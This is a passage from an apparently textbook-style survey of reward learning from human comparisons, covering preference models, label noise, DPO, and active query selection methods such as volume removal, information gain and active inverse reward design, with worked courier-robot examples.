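Under this formula every answer has a probability of at least 0.05, which limits the effect of a single slip. When the owner with g = 12 pressed the wrong button, the odds moved towards g = 1 by a factor of about 16,000 under the plain noisy-rational model, compared with about 14 under this formula.

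In the 2017 experiments, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. An answer from a person was between half as useful and just as useful as one computed from the true reward, except on the task with a four-legged "ant", where it was more useful. People had been told to prefer an ant that stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk.

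People made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, and the agent improved substantially on most of them. In the driving game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour. Each result with human comparisons came from a single run, so small differences between these results mean little.

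When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the learned reward worked poorly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The comparisons covered only the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so the reward was unreliable for the better play later in training. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

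### The same likelihood in language models

For a language model, a whole answer again counts as a single action, so each "clip" is one step long. Liu and colleagues describe the usual reward model as a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It is trained with the cross-entropy loss above, applied to pairs of answers to the same prompt.

A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the same likelihood without a separate reward model. After reward learning, the standard procedure looks for a language model π that earns a high reward but stays close to a reference model π_ref, with a penalty of strength κ for moving away. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, restate the known solution, in which π(y | x), the probability of answer y to prompt x, is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/κ). This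 is Ortega and Braun's formula with the reference model as the habit. Solving it for the reward gives

R(x, y) = κ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + κ log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. That difference contains only probabilities that the language models can compute. DPO puts it into the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the language model directly. This removes a stage of training but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose.

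### What is the person comparing?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends.

Suppose the courier robot is five minutes from the customer and each minute of travel has a reward of −1. In one two-minute clip it drives towards the customer, and in the other it drives into a dead end.

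| Clip | Summed reward | Minutes to the customer at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the customer | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Into the dead end | −2 | 7 | 4 |

The summed rewards are equal, so Christiano and colleagues' model predicts that people would be split evenly between the two clips. Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour:

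regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

A clip's regret is V at its start, minus the sum of the reward collected during the clip and V at its end, where V is the most reward that anyone could collect from a given state onwards. The dead-end clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. In the regret model, the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)), where σ is the logistic function, so people would choose a clip with zero regret over the dead-end clip 98 per cent of the time.

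When outcomes are random, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the expected value of each action. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas summed reward would favour that clip. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are trained and asked. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which should have pushed them towards judging by summed reward. Yet the people who gave credit for merely catching up with a car in Enduro were apparently thinking about what would come next.

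To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with the reward expressed in dollars, and then asked them to compare short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

| Model | Loss per answer on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
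| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model predicted them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 is roughly what one would get by giving each recorded answer a probability of 0.57, and the equivalent probability for summed reward is 0.54. Part of the remaining loss comes from ties, and the game was meant to be one in which people could spot bad driving but had trouble finding the best route.

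The choice of model also affected the learned policies. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model almost always did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without it. These results come from only one simple game, in which every action had a predictable result.

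Some problems with summed reward don't depend on human psychology. Adding the same number to the reward of every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the change. But changing the courier's reward per minute from −1 to +1 would make never arriving the robot's best policy. Knox and colleagues prove that, when a task can end early, even unlimited comparisons based on summed reward may not determine the best policy, whereas comparisons based on regret do. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed time, as Christiano and colleagues did.

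*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people answer according to regret and the designer fits a summed reward. Regret adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, and the designer will mistake those shortfalls for rewards. In the dead-end example, each step into the dead end would get −2 and each step towards the customer 0, although the true reward of every step is −1. If the free constant is set so that the best action always gets 0, this does no harm in the original town. The fitted rewards are then the true reward with potential-based shaping added, so a robot that maximises them takes the best action everywhere.

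The learned numbers become harmful when the town changes. Suppose a new footbridge lets the robot get from the dead end to the customer in one minute, cutting the trip from 5 minutes to 3. The learned numbers still give −4 for driving to the bridge and 0 for the old route. Correct shaping would give +6 for crossing the bridge, enough to outweigh the −4, but none of the comparisons included a step with a positive number, so nothing in the training data would lead the network to predict one. The robot would probably keep to the old route.

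Regret is harder to use because V must be recomputed for every candidate reward, which requires the same kind of planning that makes learning from demonstrations so demanding. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes summed reward as still the most common model and says that the main method for training language models can be derived from either model. The two models agree when both options start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, as with two complete answers to one self-contained question. They can differ in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer later.

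### Labels that are wrong at random

Labels in real datasets are unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online compared answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, and agreed with its labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

The simplest kind of noise reverses each label with the same probability ε. If the better answer in a pair should win with probability p, it then wins with probability (1 − 2ε)p + ε. As long as ε is below one half, this stays above 0.5 whenever p does, so enough data will still reveal the right order. But the learned differences in reward shrink. With ε = 0.1, a true difference of 2 looks like 1.4, and a difference of 5 looks like 2.1. A random label is wrong only half the time, so the 10 per cent of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed has the same effect as ε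 = 0.05.

If the designer knows ε, a correction removes this distortion on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. Below that, noise mainly increases the number of labels needed. For closely matched answers, this number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so it is about 2.8 times as large at ε = 0.2 as it would be without noise, and 25 times as large at ε = 0.4.

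Some errors that look one-sided have the same effect as reversing labels at random. Suppose a faulty form records 20 per cent of votes for the right-hand answer as votes for the left-hand one, but never the reverse. If the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, this is equivalent to reversing 10 per cent of all labels at random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general form of this equivalence. The equivalence requires the error to depend on the answer's position and not on its content.

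Wu measured the effect of random reversals by training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF while swapping up to half the labels. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6 per cent for the larger. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped. This largely follows from the formula, since random reversals shrink differences in reward long before they change the order, though Wu presents it as a hidden failure. Smaller differences matter mainly when something else is weighed against the reward, such as the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

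Wu found a more worrying result when optimising the reward. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers and used each reward model to pick the best. The benefit of this selection shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50 per cent. Yet all the models gave the winning answers higher scores as the number of candidates increased, so someone watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu judged the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels, which are themselves far from perfect.

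An experiment from September 2026 varied the amount of data as well as the noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a language model's answers can improve when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They derive a limit proportional to

√min(K, log M)

leaving out a constant inside the logarithm. K is the amount by which the language model may depart from its starting point. Once K is large enough, only more comparisons help, and they help very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40 per cent.

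To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 300,000 pairs of answers, once by always preferring the answer with the higher reward and once by drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model. The two sets differed on 33.6 per cent of the labels. Smaller reward models trained on either set followed the predicted curve. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best reward achieved with noiseless labels and 95.1 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, a curve in plain log M fitted that model just as well.

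So learning can still work when a third of the labels are wrong, but this noise was of the most favourable kind. The errors came from the same formula that the reward models were fitting, so they were frequent when two answers were nearly equal and rare when one was clearly better. The quality of the fit also reflects only the shape of the curve, and noise could reduce the improvement at every value of M without changing that shape. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

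### Errors that do not average out

Wu also reversed the labels of particular pairs. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs closest in reward nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30 per cent furthest apart left it largely intact. In both cases every label in the chosen group was wrong, so collecting more labels in the same way would only have repeated the error. With the Bradley-Terry noise in the scaling study, by contrast, close pairs had many wrong labels, but most labels still favoured the better answer.

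*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise is widespread in public preference datasets and that disagreement is greater for complex or ambiguous prompts. This disagreement is harmless if the answers to those prompts are close in quality, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts nearly even choices between such answers, but it is harmful if people misread the prompt in the same way.

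Errors that favour one kind of answer are the hardest to remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how raters' condition while working, which many of them may share, can shift their judgements in a consistent direction, for example by moving a preference from 0.50 to 0.53. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds such an error in judgements of harm, where inconsistent answers lean permissive.

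A shift of three percentage points is easy to miss in a small sample. With 100 labels for a pair of equally good answers, chance alone moves the observed share by about five points. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by only half a point, and the reward model will reliably score one answer 0.12 units higher than the other. More labels from the same raters would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the correct value of zero.

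## Choosing the most informative question

A designer may learn a lot about the reward from a comparison, or nothing, as when both of the courier's routes cross the same lawn. People will answer only so many questions, so each one should be informative. In active learning, the machine uses what it has already inferred to choose the next question, called a query, which is usually a pair of trajectories. It ranks possible queries by a score called the acquisition function.

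### The loop

An active learner repeatedly samples candidate rewards from the current posterior, scores many possible queries against that sample, asks the person the highest-scoring query, and updates the posterior with the answer. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) draw 1,000 weight vectors with a sampler related to PolicyWalk. They then approximate any average over the posterior with an average over those vectors.

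To score a query, the learner needs the probability of each answer under each candidate reward. This is quick to compute for a comparison, because it depends only on the features of the two trajectories and requires no planning. Finding good pairs of trajectories to score takes much longer.

Planning the best series of questions, allowing for every possible answer, is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Learners therefore work greedily, choosing each question as though it were the last.

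### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score a query by the "volume" its answer would remove from the set of candidate rewards. Each candidate's share of the volume starts as its prior probability, so the shares add up to 1. After an answer, the learner multiplies each share by the probability of that answer if that candidate were the true reward, but skips the last step of Bayes' rule, which would rescale the shares to add up to 1 again. The volume removed is the amount by which their total falls short of 1.

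If the person never errs, this is the total probability of the candidates the answer rules out. The best question then splits the candidates in half, as when someone guesses a number by repeated halving.

Let P̄(q) be the probability of answer q, averaged over the sampled rewards. Answer q removes a volume of 1 − P̄(q). As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the 2017 score is the smaller of the two possible removals, so a query with a high score removes a lot of volume whichever answer the person gives. A later version uses the expected removal:

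volume removal = 1 − [P̄(A)² + P̄(B)²]

With two options, both versions rank queries in the same order. Both reach their highest value, one half, when the learner assigns equal probability to the two answers.

A learner that chooses questions greedily is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. This holds even if the best strategy plans ahead for every possible answer. For example, three times as many questions are enough to remove at least 95 per cent as much volume (ε = 0.05). The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, since a question cannot remove volume that an earlier one has already removed.

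Sadigh and colleagues constructed each query by searching the continuous space of possible drives, including the movements of other traffic, for the best pair of trajectories, rather than choosing from a fixed list. In driving simulations, their method converged on the desired reward faster than non-active methods and methods that did not construct their own queries. They then ran a study with real people. Bıyık and Sadigh later found that people's driving preferences were very similar, which they describe as consistent with the 2017 results.

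### The best query may be useless

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), which Sadigh co-authored, exposes a basic flaw in volume removal. It proves that a query consisting of two identical trajectories achieves the highest possible score. The person can only pick at random, so each answer has a probability of one half under every candidate reward. Every candidate loses half its volume, but their relative probabilities stay the same.

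Ten such questions would remove 99.9 per cent of the volume, the most any strategy can be sure of removing with that many, but would leave the posterior unchanged. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the robot learns nothing from the answers.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect search. The score has many local peaks, and an optimiser usually stops at one of them before it finds a pair of identical trajectories. The query at that peak may be informative, so a more thorough search could have made the questions worse.

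Volume removal can also choose questions whose options are nearly identical. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. The robot might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

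The printed proof averages the squared probabilities, whereas the robot's formula above squares the averages. Under the proof's version, a query is optimal only if every candidate reward makes both answers equally likely. Under the robot's formula, a pair of identical trajectories is merely tied for best with any query whose answer the learner cannot predict.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the query with the highest information gain, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the learner's:

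information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If one answer has probability p and the other 1 − p, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, written H, measures how hard an answer is to predict. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. H(answer) is the entropy given everything the learner has inferred so far. H(answer | w) is the entropy that would remain for someone who knew that the person's weights were w, and the learner averages it over the sampled weights.

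The difference equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward, because the answer and the reward are equally informative about each other. The learner can therefore score a query without computing the posterior that each answer would produce. This takes the same order of computation as volume removal.

In the courier example at β = 1, suppose that g, the penalty in minutes for crossing one lawn, is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The robot can ask the person to make one of three choices: between path A and an identical copy of it, between path A and path B, or between a 2-minute path over two lawns and a 6-minute path over none. In the two-lawn question, the path over the lawns is better by two minutes if g = 1 and worse by two minutes if g = 3.

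| Question | Chance that the owner picks the better path | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A against itself | no better path | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path A against path B | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 2 minutes and two lawns against 6 minutes and none | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit for all three questions, so volume removal scores them equally. The owner's uncertainty is 1 bit for the identical paths, 0.84 bits for A against B, and 0.53 bits for the two-lawn question. Subtracting these from 1 gives the values in the last column.

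This is why information gain favours easy questions. A query scores well when the learner can't predict the person's answer but the person could answer easily, whatever their preferences. In the plate example, a choice between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second splits the range at the same point as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, but people can tell the first two speeds apart more easily.

If a person never errs and is never indifferent, their uncertainty is zero, and the two scores rank pairs in the same order. Volume removal would be reasonable if people answered that reliably, but it counts the unpredictability of a careless answer as uncertainty about the reward.

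Bıyık and colleagues claim a guarantee for information gain like the one for volume removal. But this guarantee relies on a 1978 theorem about choosing a set of items, whereas the robot chooses each question after hearing the earlier answers, so it is less clear what the guarantee implies for the robot's actual sequence of questions.

Information gain also depends on the human model to predict which questions are easy, a limitation Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Under the noisy-rational model, larger contrasts between options are always easier to judge. Comparing a 2-minute path over five lawns with a 12-minute path over none would yield 0.94 bits. If the owner answers at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same question yields 0.69 bits, and no comparison can yield more than 0.71. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model will therefore tend to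 overestimate the information gained from large contrasts, where occasional random answers matter most.

### Tests on simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in 2019 on four simulated tasks. One was an abstract linear system, and the others were driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching among obstacles with a robot arm. For each task, they generated 100 simulated users with random weights and let the learner choose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories. They measured progress by the cosine of the angle between the inferred and true weight vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and does not depend on the reward's overall scale.

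Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on its questions than on those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than on random questions. The simulations generated these mistakes using the same kind of human model that the robot assumed, so they favour any score that relies on that model.

The tests with people lack this advantage. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a real Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

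Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal also produced more pairs they could not tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing. At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and on average they preferred the one for the reward learned with information gain. Bıyık and colleagues skipped this test for the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

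In the final comparison, people judge directly whether the robot behaves as they want, which is useful because nobody needs to know their true weights. But the study did not give participants randomly chosen questions, so it shows the advantage of information gain over volume removal but not how much active questioning helps overall. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same comparison on the same four tasks, with the same conclusion.

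### Letting people answer "about equal"

People who can't see a difference between two trajectories may prefer to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer to the human model, using a threshold δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The formula for P(B) is the formula for P(A) with A and B exchanged. At δ = 0, the "about equal" answer has probability zero, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. At δ = 1, an owner comparing two paths that differ by one minute picks the better one 50 per cent of the time, says "about equal" 38 per cent and picks the worse one 12 per cent.

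Adding this option to the courier's questions changes the scores as follows, again with δ = 1.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Path A against itself | 0.64 | 0 |
| Path A against path B | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 2 minutes and two lawns against 6 minutes and none | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Volume removal now ranks the identical paths last, because the learner can partly predict that the owner will call them equal. But it still ranks A against B above the two-lawn question, which is easier and almost three times as informative. Information gain ranks the questions as before, and both useful questions yield slightly more information than they did without the option.

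In the 2019 simulations, the "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning with either score. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded every "about equal" response, learning slowed on the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, so those answers were informative in themselves. Discarding them made little difference in the linear system. The option still helped when the learner did not know each simulated user's δ. The study with people allowed only A or B as answers, so it did not test whether real users say "about equal" as the formula predicts.

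### When to stop asking

Each question takes up some of the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues assign every query a penalty, subtract it from the query's information gain, and have the robot stop asking when every remaining query has a penalty larger than its gain. They prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof compares stopping now with asking a fixed number of further questions. A robot that can decide again after every answer sometimes does better by continuing past the point where the rule would stop it.

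Suppose the courier robot is already 90 per cent sure that g = 3, and the best available question is the two-lawn question, which carries a penalty of 0.2 bits. Asking it would yield 0.19 bits, so a robot following the rule would stop. But about one time in five, the owner would give the surprising answer, leaving the robot nearly undecided between g = 1 and g = 3. Asking again would then yield 0.47 bits. If the robot asks once and continues only after a surprise, the expected gain minus the expected penalty is about 0.04 bits. The loss from stopping is small here, but a robot that follows the rule can miss a worthwhile check on a confident belief.

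Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users with two kinds of cost. One was the same for every question, and the other was lower for questions whose trajectories differ mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. They set the cost level using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 new ones. The rule stopped the questions when total information minus cost was close to its maximum. A designer would still have to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

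### Asking ten questions at once

Searching carefully for each question can keep the person waiting. In Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 simulations, a learner that used volume removal to choose one query at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) write in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that participants in an earlier study raised concerns about the speed of active questioning.

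Bıyık and Sadigh chose ten questions at a time and updated the posterior only after all ten answers, which cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. Part of this improvement came from choosing among 500,000 pairs computed in advance, which the slower learner did not do. They acknowledge this but argue that updating after every answer would be slow anyway. A batch also lets several people with the same preferences answer different questions at the same time.

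The learner has to choose every question in a batch before seeing any answers, so the ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly the same. In the courier example, asking the two-lawn question once yields 0.47 bits, and asking it again adds only 0.21. The repetition adds information only because the owner may have answered wrongly the first time.

A good batch therefore needs questions that are informative and different from each other. Bıyık and Sadigh's most successful method, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions. It finds the two that are most alike, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left. Two other methods group similar questions into ten clusters and take one from each.

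On the simulated linear system, where answers were noisy, one-at-a-time questioning needed the fewest questions to reach a given accuracy. Successive elimination came next on average, and random questioning did worst. On two of the other four tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, one-at-a-time questioning learned poorly, probably because its search got stuck. The guarantee is also weaker for batches. With batches of ten, it requires ten times as many questions, because the proof counts only the best question in each batch.

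Ten people then answered 150 questions on driving and tossing. About 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving in one scenario, and about 100 for reasonable results in tossing. Two people's driving weights differed from the rest. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other saw some collisions as near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. If a person's idea of a collision differs from the feature's definition, the learned weight will be hard to interpret however well the learner chooses its questions.

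Biyik, Anari and Sadigh replaced volume removal with information gain and chose batches of questions with a determinantal point process, which makes a batch more likely to be chosen if its questions are informative and different from each other. In the standard form, two questions with quality scores a and b and similarity s have a joint weight of a²b²(1 − s²), which is zero if the questions are identical. Biyik and colleagues report that this method performed best of those they compared in simulation.

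### Where to start and what to learn

An active learner with no prior information asks its first questions about rewards that nobody would plausibly hold. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* therefore combines comparisons with demonstrations. The learner can first infer a rough posterior from a few demonstrations and use it as the prior for choosing questions. In the courier example, one delivery along path B raises the probability of g = 3 to 0.73. The expected information from the two-lawn question then falls from 0.47 bits to 0.38, because the delivery has already provided some of that information.

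The learners described so far all model the reward as a weighted sum of features. Suppose a customer wants lunch at noon, neither early nor late. No single weight on the arrival time can express this, because the reward would either always rise or always fall with time. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. The learner can then represent a reward that peaks at noon, and choose questions about the parts of the function that are still uncertain. Fitting a Gaussian process takes more computation than fitting a few weights, which is another reason to ask questions in batches. Neural networks can represent even more flexible rewards, but their uncertainty is harder to measure.

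Information gain also counts every bit about the weights equally, even if the robot will never use it. Suppose g is equally likely to be 3 or 12. The owner's choice between a 2-minute path over one lawn and a 9.5-minute path over none would yield 0.91 bits. But a robot that only ever chooses between paths A and B would go round the lawn for either value of g, so the answer would not change its behavior.

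Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) address this in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* by scoring questions by what they reveal about behaviour rather than about the weights. Two candidate rewards that lead to the same behaviour then count as one, so the question about 3 or 12 has no value for this robot. The designer then has to decide which behaviour matters. If the robot later moves to a town where the way round takes 9.5 minutes, the difference between 3 and 12 will matter a great deal.

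Another way to focus on useful questions is to ask them during the task. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a car that comes up behind slower traffic and asks whether to slow down or overtake if it has not yet learned how aggressively the person likes to drive. In driving tests, this approach needed fewer questions on average than either of two alternatives and scored significantly higher. However, a question during a drive distracts the person, who may have little time to answer.

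### Choosing between proxy rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that follow-up questions would improve inverse reward design (IRD). *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for choosing these questions. The learner offers the designer a small set of proxy rewards, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The learner updates its posterior with the IRD likelihood, then uses information gain to choose the next set.

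Their example is a flight-booking assistant. Its user, Alice, would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant chooses the best flight in training, a nonstop daytime flight for 7 dollars. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one in training. When the assistant books from a new list, it buys a cheaper overnight flight that she does not want.

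Plain IRD can't correct this, because Alice's reward shows only which training flight she considers best. Active IRD can offer her two rewards that ignore layovers. One leads the assistant to an 8-dollar daytime flight and the other to a 6-dollar overnight flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but if the two are otherwise alike, her choice of the daytime flight suggests she would pay more than 2 dollars to avoid flying overnight.

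Asking a designer to compare inferior options can reveal far more than asking only for the best one. If a perfectly reliable designer chooses the best of ten proxies that lead to different behaviour, there are ten possible answers, and repeating the question adds no information. If the designer compares the proxies in pairs, the learner could discover the complete ranking, out of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

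Small sets also remove two difficulties of plain IRD. The normalising constant becomes a sum over the few proxies in the set, so computing it no longer requires planning with every reward the designer might have written. And nobody has to guess which proxies the designer could have chosen, because the learner supplied them.

Mindermann and colleagues tried two types of query. In a discrete query, the designer chooses from a few complete reward functions. The learner builds this set one reward at a time from a pool of 100, for which it has already computed the behaviour. In a feature query, the designer sets one or a few weights, perhaps with sliders, while the learner fixes the others at values that make the answer informative. Feature queries cover many possible rewards without requiring the designer to compare them all, but the learner took a few seconds on a graphics processor to choose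 each query.

The experiments in "Active Inverse Reward Design" used two tasks with 20 features each. In one, the learner chose among 100 simulated flights. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid that contained objects to approach or avoid. The learner asked 20 questions in one training environment, then planned with the posterior mean in 100 new ones. Success was measured by regret, or lost reward.

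Even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than plain IRD after as few as five questions. Large sets did better on the first question, because they reveal more about what the designer considers best, but small sets became more useful once the learner mostly knew this. Active selection did much better than random selection, and its advantage grew over time because a random question became less likely to address the remaining uncertainty as the posterior narrowed. Building sets one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets.

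In a harder test, the true reward also depended on products of pairs of features, while the designer still answered questions about weighted sums. The learner could infer the more complex reward because it used only the behaviour each proxy produced. When it wrongly assumed the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident but had high regret in new environments. Low uncertainty is therefore a poor sign of success unless one of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

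These tests used only simulated designers, who made errors at the rate the learner assumed. Larger discrete sets lowered total regret over the 20 questions, but the tests assumed that people would judge a large set as accurately as a small one, which Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They suggest that real designers would be more accurate with small sets, which would favour active IRD over plain IRD, but they did not test this.

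Active IRD also leaves the original lava problem unsolved. Suppose the training environment contains no lava, and the learner asks the designer to choose between a proxy that penalises lava and one that rewards it. Both proxies lead to the same behaviour in training, so the information gain is zero. Mindermann and colleagues planned to address this by letting the learner choose the training environments as well as the proxies. The learner could then ask about a map with lava, but only if someone had included lava among the possible map features.

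## Active questioning with neural-network reward models

The active learners described above drew many candidate rewards from the posterior before each question. That is practical for a dozen feature weights but not for a neural network. A sampler such as PolicyWalk changes the reward a little at a time, so with millions of parameters it would need an enormous number of steps to cover the plausible settings. Assuming that the posterior is Gaussian (bell-shaped) does not solve the problem, because a Gaussian's covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters. A million parameters would require a trillion entries, or about 4 terabytes. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, add that the true posterior can have many separate peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

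Learners with neural reward models therefore approximate the posterior. Each approximation produces some plausible reward models that the learner can use to estimate information gain or another score, but it also leaves out some of the uncertainty.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

In their 2017 experiments with short clips, Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on the same comparisons and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. The networks in such an ensemble start from different random parameters and usually process the data in different orders. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere, so the learner treats them as samples from the posterior.

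Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, and five is a very small sample. The networks also won't necessarily disagree where data are missing. If none of the comparisons involved lava, all five may assign it the same reward, and the learner then won't ask about it.

The result also depends on how the learner measures disagreement. Suppose one network gives A a 49 per cent chance of beating B and another gives it 51 per cent. If the learner compares only the predicted winners, these networks disagree as much as two that give 10 and 90 per cent. But the information gain is 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second. Zhou and Biyik compared information gain with disagreement and with the entropy of the predicted answer, using five ways of approximating the posterior. Information gain was the only measure with which active questioning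 matched or beat random questioning for all five.

Some versions need less computation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble of small networks on top of one large, fixed network. Dropout trains a single network while randomly switching off some of its parameters, and treats each random pattern as a different sample. It takes little computation, but several researchers have found that it approximates the posterior poorly.

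### A Bayesian last layer

The reward model for a language model often ends in a weighted sum, R = w·φ, where the rest of the network computes the features φ. Liu and colleagues list 768 such features for the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3. If the learner treats the features as known, only the weights w are uncertain, so it is again inferring a linear reward.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use the Laplace approximation for these weights. They first train the network as usual, which gives the best-fitting weights ŵ. They then measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around ŵ, since a steep rise leaves few plausible alternatives. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the matrix of curvatures is

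H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ + a term from the prior

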